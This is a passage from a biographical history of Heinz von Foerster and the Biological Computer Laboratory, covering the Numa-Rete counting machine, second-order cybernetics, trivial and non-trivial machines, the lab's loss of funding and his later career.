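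The curve was a serious attempt to describe the data, and parts of the argument have held up. DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, says von Foerster was right that human ingenuity would keep most of the world fed. News.at's *Weltuntergang am 13.11.2026* (2026) treats the curve's failure as a warning against mistaking historical patterns for universal laws, which is fair whatever von Foerster intended.

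### The Numa-Rete

For his doctoral project, the Adaptive Reorganizing Automaton of 1960, Babcock tried to build a self-organizing system that people could watch. It was a network of artificial nerve cells whose connections transmitted signals more strongly with use. When activity dropped, a separate component fed in random signals. The automaton performed no useful task, and its final organization depended on its history of inputs.

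A machine that has to learn everything needs a great many connections. Von Foerster and Babcock therefore also studied "preorganization", in which fixed circuits pick out one property of the input and discard the rest. The Numa-Rete, whose name combines "number" with the Latin for "net", picked out the number of objects placed on it. Weston designed it, and it cost $1,200 to build in 1961. It had a square of 12 by 12 photocells connected to flip-flops, circuits that can be in either of two states. When someone put a few opaque objects on the square, a display showed their number a fifth of a second later.

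The basic operation was to look for edges. Each circuit took twice the signal from its own photocell and subtracted the signals from the cells on either side. Give a lit cell the value 1 and a dark cell 0. A lit cell between two lit cells then produces 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, and a lit cell with an object on one side produces 2 − 1 − 0 = 1. An object that covers part of a row has a lit cell at each end, so the row's total is 2, and half of that is the number of objects in the row. (The negative values from dark cells at the edge have to be left out, or everything would add up to zero.)

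Most objects cover several rows, so adding the rows together would count them several times. According to a *New Scientist* caption that Asaro reproduces, the machine compared the number of edges in neighbouring rows, added up the differences and divided by four. For a solid block, two edges appear in its first row and two disappear after its last, so the differences add up to four and the machine counts one object.

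Asaro writes that the machine could also count objects with holes in them, but the method he describes cannot do this. It would count a ring as two objects, because two more edges appear where the hole begins and two disappear where it ends, so the differences add up to eight. It would also count a U-shaped object as two. Perhaps the flip-flops kept track of which dark cells belonged together, but neither Müller nor Asaro describes a circuit that did so.

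Admirers have called the Numa-Rete the first parallel computer, and it was certainly designed to work in parallel. A conventional digital computer would examine the cells one after another and keep a running total. In the Numa-Rete, many simple circuits worked at the same time, and none of them counted in the ordinary sense. But Asaro doubts that it was fully parallel. It switched on its rows of photocells in sequence, with 12 calculations at each of 12 steps, and a user had to reset it before it could count again. According to the laboratory's technical reports, the rows were switched on in sequence to save money.

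The Numa-Rete was an early parallel machine, but not the first. ENIAC, the American electronic computer completed in 1945, could run several of its arithmetic units at once. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt's Mark I Perceptron, which learned to classify images from a square of 400 photocells, was working by 1960. The Numa-Rete had one fixed task, and its makers often called it a toy.

The laboratory built a second version with 20 by 20 cells and planned one with up to 400 by 400, which would also recognise other properties of shapes. The plan ended when the Navy withdrew its funding. Asaro says this happened suddenly at the end of 1963, when von Foerster submitted his final report. Müller's list gives July 1961 as the end of the contract, so either the Navy extended it or the report was very late.

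### Bionics and artificial intelligence

Jack Steele, an Air Force flight surgeon and psychiatrist, coined the word "bionics" in 1958 for the design of machines based on living systems. He thought the people he needed were badly suited to working together because biologists liked to observe and had no interest in design, engineers resented the messiness of biology, and mathematicians removed everything interesting about a nerve cell to make their equations solvable. The Air Force held the first bionics symposium in September 1960, and von Foerster wrote the foreword to its proceedings. The Dynamic Signal Analyzer was almost exactly what Steele had in mind, because it applied knowledge of anatomy to an engineering problem.

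The mathematician John McCarthy had given artificial intelligence its name a few years earlier. Its founders also wanted machines that could do what minds do, but many of them thought they could ignore the biology. They wrote programs that manipulated symbols on ordinary digital computers, for example to prove theorems in logic, and judged the programs by whether they solved the problem. Von Foerster's group was interested in how an organism solves a problem, and built machines to work the same way.

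The two camps were not yet separate in 1959. McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell attended the same conference on self-organizing systems as von Foerster, McCulloch, Pask and Rosenblatt. By the end of the 1960s, artificial intelligence was a distinct field with its own funding. ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, supported it heavily at a few universities, but the Illinois list includes no ARPA grant.

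Asaro attributes the change partly to struggles over money and partly to the computer itself. Anyone who wanted to continue work on the Numa-Rete had to spend months building one, and two hand-built copies of Babcock's automaton might behave quite differently. Researchers could send a program elsewhere on a reel of tape and run it on a similar machine with little or no change. Business and government were also paying to make digital computers cheaper and more reliable, which nobody was doing for machines like the Numa-Rete.

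These advantages had little to do with whether brains work like digital computers. A digital computer could simulate a network of nerve cells just as well as it could carry out a proof in logic, and by the late 1960s such simulations had displaced analog machines even at the bionics conferences.

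## Why did the laboratory close, and what did he do and argue afterwards?

The laboratory closed because its federal money ran out between 1969 and 1972 and nobody replaced it. By then von Foerster had turned from building machines to asking how people come to know things, which appealed to his students much more than to his sponsors. He took these ideas to California, where family therapists and management consultants became his audience. His ideas later gained many readers in German-speaking countries.

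### Maturana and second-order cybernetics

Von Foerster met Humberto Maturana at a conference in Europe, visited his laboratory in Santiago in the mid-1960s and then invited him to Illinois. Maturana had earlier studied frog vision with Jerome Lettvin at MIT. According to *The Past-Future of Cybernetics* (Pangaro, 2003), their work presented the frog's whole nervous system, down to the cells of the retina, as serving to get the frog what it needs. On this view, the frog's eye does not send the brain a neutral picture of the world.

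In Illinois, Maturana worked on *Biology of Cognition*, which the laboratory issued as a report in 1970. It led to his theory of autopoiesis, or self-production, which he developed with his student Francisco Varela. An autopoietic system consists of parts that interact to produce the same kinds of parts. A living cell, for example, produces the molecules it is made of.

Müller thinks the challenge from the Chileans probably helped von Foerster develop second-order cybernetics, but says that neither von Foerster nor Maturana derived his ideas from the other. The two gave papers at a 1969 conference that read like replies to each other. Pangaro tried to trace von Foerster's influence on Maturana and Pask but concluded that he could not, because the three men's ideas were too closely interwoven.

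The phrase "cybernetics of cybernetics" began as a title that von Foerster gave to a talk by Margaret Mead from about 1968. He was editing the talk and could not reach her in the Pacific, so he chose a title that reflected how she had spoken about cybernetics in a cybernetic way. In *Ethics and Second-Order Cybernetics*, a lecture to family therapists in Paris, von Foerster (1991) distinguished the cybernetics of observed systems from the cybernetics of observing systems. An engineer who describes how a thermostat controls a room is doing the first kind. The second kind also covers the engineer, who decided where the system ends and what its purpose is.

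His main example was the brain. Since it takes a brain to write a theory of the brain, a complete theory would have to explain how someone came to write it. He saw no need for a third order, because a second-order theory already applies to itself.

Von Foerster argued against a rule of scientific writing, which he stated as "The properties of the observer shall not enter the description of his observations." He replied that observing and describing are themselves properties of the observer, so removing them leaves no description. In the 1996 Heidelberg conversation, he discussed the same point with colleagues and said that an observer without language or culture would be blind and dumb.

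This is true, but it does not refute objectivity as most scientists understand it, which requires only that another competent observer would get the same result. Two observers can read the same thermometer and agree that it shows 20 degrees. Von Foerster's argument works better for the choices made before the reading, such as what to measure and which states to count as possible. His own measure of order had depended on such a choice.

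Critics objected that without objectivity, any description is as good as any other. Von Foerster answered that people use objectivity to escape responsibility, since nobody can blame an observer who is merely a copying machine. He wanted to drop the words "objective" and "subjective" altogether. His answer gives observers a good reason to take responsibility for their choices, but it doesn't help two honest observers who disagree find out which of them is mistaken.

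Riegler (2005) answers the objection more directly in *Act always so as to increase the number of scientific perspectives*. He defends radical constructivism, the view that people assemble their reality from experience rather than discover one independent of the mind. The objection is that people could then construct anything they like. Riegler replies that they could do so only in words, and that the objection leaves out the skills of perceiving and moving that everyone acquires in early childhood.

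### The student courses

In the spring of 1968, students asked von Foerster and the composer Herbert Brün for a course on heuristics, the study of how people and other systems find and solve problems. Seventy enrolled. Hutchinson says the course began that autumn in *“Nerve center” of the cybernetic world*, but gives the autumn of 1969 in a later essay, *Of Phantom Limbs and Foreign Bodies* (Open Humanities Press, 2013). The students largely ran the course themselves and finished by making a book together.

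The book, *The Whole University Catalog* (1969), was modelled on the *Whole Earth Catalog*, a handbook of the Californian counterculture. It had 96 large pages on local food, housing and university life, along with essays and poetry, and cost a dollar. It also printed a survey of 114 people's skills and interests, with answers that included "dope", "LSD" and "beat the system". Parents' groups protested. William Horsley, a state senator who chaired a commission on campus unrest, summoned von Foerster to a hearing about what he called "dirty, filthy material". Von Foerster later said that only tenure had saved his job.

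The courses still continued. They produced an ecological handbook in 1970, a book of political and psychological games in 1972 and, from the 1973–74 course, *Cybernetics of Cybernetics*, a 523-page anthology of definitions and reprinted papers. POINT, a San Francisco foundation, paid for the anthology after von Foerster asked for $16,000. Having students compile it suited the subject, because they had to decide for themselves what belonged to the field they were describing.

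### Trivial and non-trivial machines

Von Foerster's view of education rested on a distinction between two kinds of machine, which Müggenburg and Pias (2014), in *Blöde Sklaven oder lebhafte Artefakte?* ("Stupid slaves or lively artefacts?"), trace through his papers of 1970 and 1972. A trivial machine always gives the same output y for the same input x:

y = f(x).

A non-trivial machine also has an internal state z, which affects the output and which its own operation changes:

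y = f(x, z), and z' = g(x, z),

where z' is the state at the next step.

Take a machine with two inputs, A and B, and two states. In state 1 it answers A with 0 and B with 1, and in state 2 it does the reverse. Input A also switches it to the other state, while B leaves the state alone. Starting in state 1, it behaves like this:

| Step | State z | Input x | Output y | Next state z' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
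| 1 | 1 | A | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | A | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | B | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | A | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | B | 0 | 2 |

Input A gives 0 at the first step and 1 at the second. Nothing here is random, so anyone who knows the rules and the starting state can predict every output. Prediction is harder for someone who sees only the inputs and outputs. With two inputs and two outputs, only 4 trivial machines are possible, but a second internal state raises the number of possible rule sets to 256 (16 choices of f times 16 of g).

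Ashby had built a box that illustrated the same point. It had two switches and two lamps, and he asked first-year students to work out how the lamps depended on the switches. They could not, because the box changed its state each time they used it. Even with only four internal states, such a box would have about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible sets of rules.

The mathematician Edward Moore showed in 1956 that, under certain conditions, an experimenter who knows how many states such a machine has can work out its rules from the outside. Müggenburg and Pias therefore go too far when they write that an outsider cannot, even in principle, analyse or predict one. Their conclusion still holds in practice, because nobody knows how many states a person has, and the number of possibilities soon becomes too large to test.

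A non-trivial machine becomes trivial if its internal state stops changing or no longer affects the output. Von Foerster called this trivialization and had no objection to it in household goods. People want a toaster to work the same way every time, and a car that won't start one morning has behaved as a non-trivial machine. He objected to trivializing living things. In his view, behaviourist psychologists turned rats into trivial machines by putting them in boxes with little more than a lever and a food dispenser, then studied the resulting behaviour as if it were the animal's nature.

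He thought schools did the same to children. His history teacher used to ask what kind of people the Greeks were, and the only correct answer was "a cheerful people". "Philosophical" or "artistic" would have been wrong. Von Foerster learned to work out which answer the teacher expected.

The anecdote is a fair criticism of that teacher, but the general charge is too broad. A child who always gives the same answer to seven times eight has become predictable in one small respect and can do much more as a result. People also need others to be predictable in some ways, such as keeping promises. Von Foerster's fear makes most sense where an institution treats any unexpected answer as a fault.

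The same fear set him apart from many writers on automation. In the 1960s the British computer manufacturer Leon Bagrit argued that machines would take over routine work and leave people free for what was properly human. Müggenburg and Pias present von Foerster's distinction between the free and the unfree, with people and machines on both sides, as a counterpart to Bagrit's distinction between people and machines. Von Foerster worried less about who did the routine work than about people coming to treat themselves and each other as trivial machines, and he warned in 1972 that those who do not act will be acted upon.

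### Why the money ran out

The Mansfield Amendment, named after Senate majority leader Mike Mansfield and passed as part of the defence authorization law of November 1969, barred the Defense Department from paying for research without a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function. A year later Congress relaxed this to a potential relationship. Müller describes the rule more strictly, as limiting the money to projects whose results had direct military applications. In *The End of the Biological Computer Laboratory*, he calls the effect paradoxical, because opponents of the Vietnam War had wanted to restrain the military and the rule cut off research that had nothing to do with war.

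The amendment certainly hurt the laboratory, but Müller's own list of grants suggests that the decline started earlier. The laboratory had seven grants running in the spring of 1968 and three by October 1969, before the amendment became law. A year later it had only one, from the Air Force, which kept paying until September 1972. The money may have fallen faster or more slowly than the number of grants.

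Müller thinks a more immediate cause was the closure of the Directorate of Information Sciences, the Air Force office that had supported the laboratory. Its two key officials, Harold Wooster and Rowena Swanson, lost their positions. Ernst von Glasersfeld, who ran a project for them in Georgia, had been promised a larger contract but learned by telegram in January 1970 that there was no money. He believed the office pushed Wooster and Swanson out because they were civilians. The telegram came weeks after the amendment became law, so the two events were probably connected, although Müller does not show how.

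In July 1970 von Foerster wrote to Günther that he was in Washington almost every second week looking for funding. Old doors were being walled up, he wrote, and new ones stayed open only briefly. In August the Air Force turned down Günther's next project. Two years later the laboratory's only staff member was a secretary, whom von Foerster paid himself.

His main hope was a public information system that anyone could question in ordinary language. A user at a nearby terminal would receive either an answer or a further question that led towards one, and the system would add the user's question to its database. The Air Force paid for early work on this idea. In February 1972 von Foerster and his colleagues asked the National Science Foundation for $917,841 over four years to develop it as "Cognitive Technology: A Citizen-Society Problem Solving Interface", but the foundation refused.

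The reviewers objected for different reasons. A physiologist doubted that the proposed machines could handle the known range of human perception, a computer specialist wanted another programming language, and someone who seemed to be a social scientist saw little social use in a project about cognition. Another reviewer, apparently familiar with work at MIT, found the proposal "so incredible that I hardly know how to describe my reaction".

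Müller takes these comments as a sign that specialists in a single discipline judge interdisciplinary work badly, and compares the plans to early non-commercial ideas of the Internet. The comparison is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the group could have built the system. The best-known language program of the time, Terry Winograd's at MIT, could handle only conversations about a simulated table of coloured blocks. Von Foerster still said in old age that his chances had been "extremely good".

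The Air Force money was already disappearing when Horsley made his remarks in September 1970, so the row over the *Catalog* did not cause its loss, though it may have made the university less willing to help. Von Foerster said that when he told Edward Jordan, his head of department, that he was leaving, Jordan gave an audible sigh of relief.

The laboratory's shift away from usable results probably mattered more. By Müller's estimate, it published more immediately useful work in its early years than later, when von Foerster's interests moved to the theory of knowledge. Müller concludes that only a lack of funding caused the decline. The lack of funding did cause it, but a laboratory with usable results would have had a better chance of finding new sponsors once its friends in the Air Force were gone. Von Foerster blamed the closure on his own failure to raise money, which is too harsh, given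 how many of his contacts in Washington lost their jobs.

### When he retired

In the summer of 1973 von Foerster and Maturana taught a six-week course on cognition in Santiago. Two months after it ended, the armed forces overthrew the Chilean government, and von Foerster spent weeks looking for an American post for Maturana. Universities told him that Maturana had done nothing but philosophy for years. Von Foerster finally put together two half-time jobs, but Maturana decided to stay in Chile.

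Sources date von Foerster's retirement from 1974 to 1976, mostly because it happened in stages. He asked to retire in June 1974, aged 62, and by October his wife Mai was writing about the retirement as a fact. He kept an office for his twelve remaining graduate students. In 1975 the couple tried living in Pescadero, on the Californian coast, in a house that friends had offered them. The laboratory finished closing in 1976. The *Times* obituary, *Heinz von Foerster*, dates his retirement to that year, which also fits his recollection that he retired at 65. The couple moved to California permanently in 1977.

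He took the closure badly at first. Mai wrote in July 1975 that he was like an amputee with phantom pain, because he still tried to answer hundreds of requests without a laboratory to support him. She hoped he would be cured by a piece of wild land he had fallen in love with and a house they could build on it.

### Therapists, managers and the number of choices

Gregory Bateson, whom he knew from the Macy conferences, brought him into the circle of the Mental Research Institute in Palo Alto, a centre of family therapy. He began to lecture there regularly and also taught at Stanford and San José. Family therapists liked second-order cybernetics for practical reasons, since they treated a quarrel as a loop in which each person reacts to the others, and a therapist who joins the conversation becomes part of the loop. Management consultants, who face a similar problem when they advise a company,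 later took up his ideas.

Von Foerster said he had learned from the therapists too. Left alone behind a one-way mirror during a session, he turned off the sound and watched a family of four move their lips and hands, while a boy bit his nails, stopping only once. The therapist later told him the session had gone very well. He concluded that language, like a dance, takes two people.

In the Paris lecture he connected this with ethics. Some questions are decidable because the rules of the framework in which we ask them already fix the answer, such as whether 3,396,714 is divisible by 2. He also counted Fermat's Last Theorem as decidable, although Andrew Wiles didn't prove it until a few years later. Other questions are undecidable in principle, and he claimed that these are the only ones we can decide, because nothing forces the answer on us, and that we are therefore responsible for what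 we choose. He thought that people who say "I had no choice" are trying to pass this responsibility on, and that hierarchies often exist to help them do so.

His examples are weaker than the principle. He called the origin of the universe undecidable because nobody was there to watch it, but by that standard the age of a rock would be undecidable too. He also mentioned that radio antennas pick up remnants of the Big Bang, which is evidence for one of the answers. Whether to see oneself as part of the world or as a spectator is a better example, because no measurement could settle it.

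His rule for action was "Act always so as to increase the number of choices." It follows from his dislike of trivialization, since a person with only one possible response is a trivial machine. It leaves open whose choices count when one person's freedom reduces another's, and whether ten bad options are better than one good one. He called the rule an imperative, and it sounds like a command, although he held that ethics means telling oneself "I shall" and that "Thou shalt" belongs to moral codes. He also said he tried to keep ethics implicit in whatever he talked about.

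### What he said about copying a mind

Around 1989 von Foerster appeared on High Tech Heroes, an American television programme. The host, Sherwin Gooch, introduced him as Wittgenstein's nephew with a doctorate from Breslau, and he corrected neither claim. Gooch asked whether a person could read out the information in a brain and keep a backup copy. Von Foerster called this "a nonsensical question". He said that information is not a commodity that someone can store or pass on, and that marks on paper become information only when somebody reads them. He asked where in a car the information that makes it drive is stored.

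Gooch had a good answer. He said he wanted to copy the brain's structure and did not need to call it stored information. Von Foerster conceded that this was "not bad" but objected that one would first have to know the structure. That is a practical difficulty and doesn't make the question nonsensical. He also said, without giving a further reason, that even a rough copy was impossible. He was talking about copying a particular person, and did not say on the programme whether another kind of machine could think.

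### Europe and the late honours

Müller cites Stefano Franchi's report that nobody at Illinois remembered the laboratory ten years after it closed. But von Foerster became much better known in the German-speaking countries in these years, partly through the Bielefeld sociologist Niklas Luhmann. In *Soziale Systeme* (1984), Luhmann described society as a system of communications that produce further communications, and made von Foerster's ideas about observers, self-reference and self-organization central to the theory.

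Luhmann also borrowed autopoiesis, which was more contentious. Von Foerster told Gooch that the concept's inventors would fight its application to governments and companies. They had defined it for living systems, whose molecules physically produce one another. It is not obvious that one conversation produces the next in the same sense. Von Foerster did not take sides on the programme.

In his eighties he still travelled to Europe to lecture. In 1996 he met Glasersfeld at a conference in Heidelberg on reinventing the school. A few months earlier, he had told Glasersfeld that the listener determines the meaning of a statement, and Glasersfeld had called this complete madness. Von Foerster was amused to hear him now tell the audience that a teacher may say anything but the pupil has to make sense of it.

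That year the University of Vienna made him an honorary professor, and he spent his 85th birthday in the Vienna house Wittgenstein had helped design. In 2001 he won the first Viktor Frankl Prize, named after the psychiatrist who had sent von Foerster's book on memory to a publisher more than fifty years earlier. He died at home in Pescadero on 2 October 2002.
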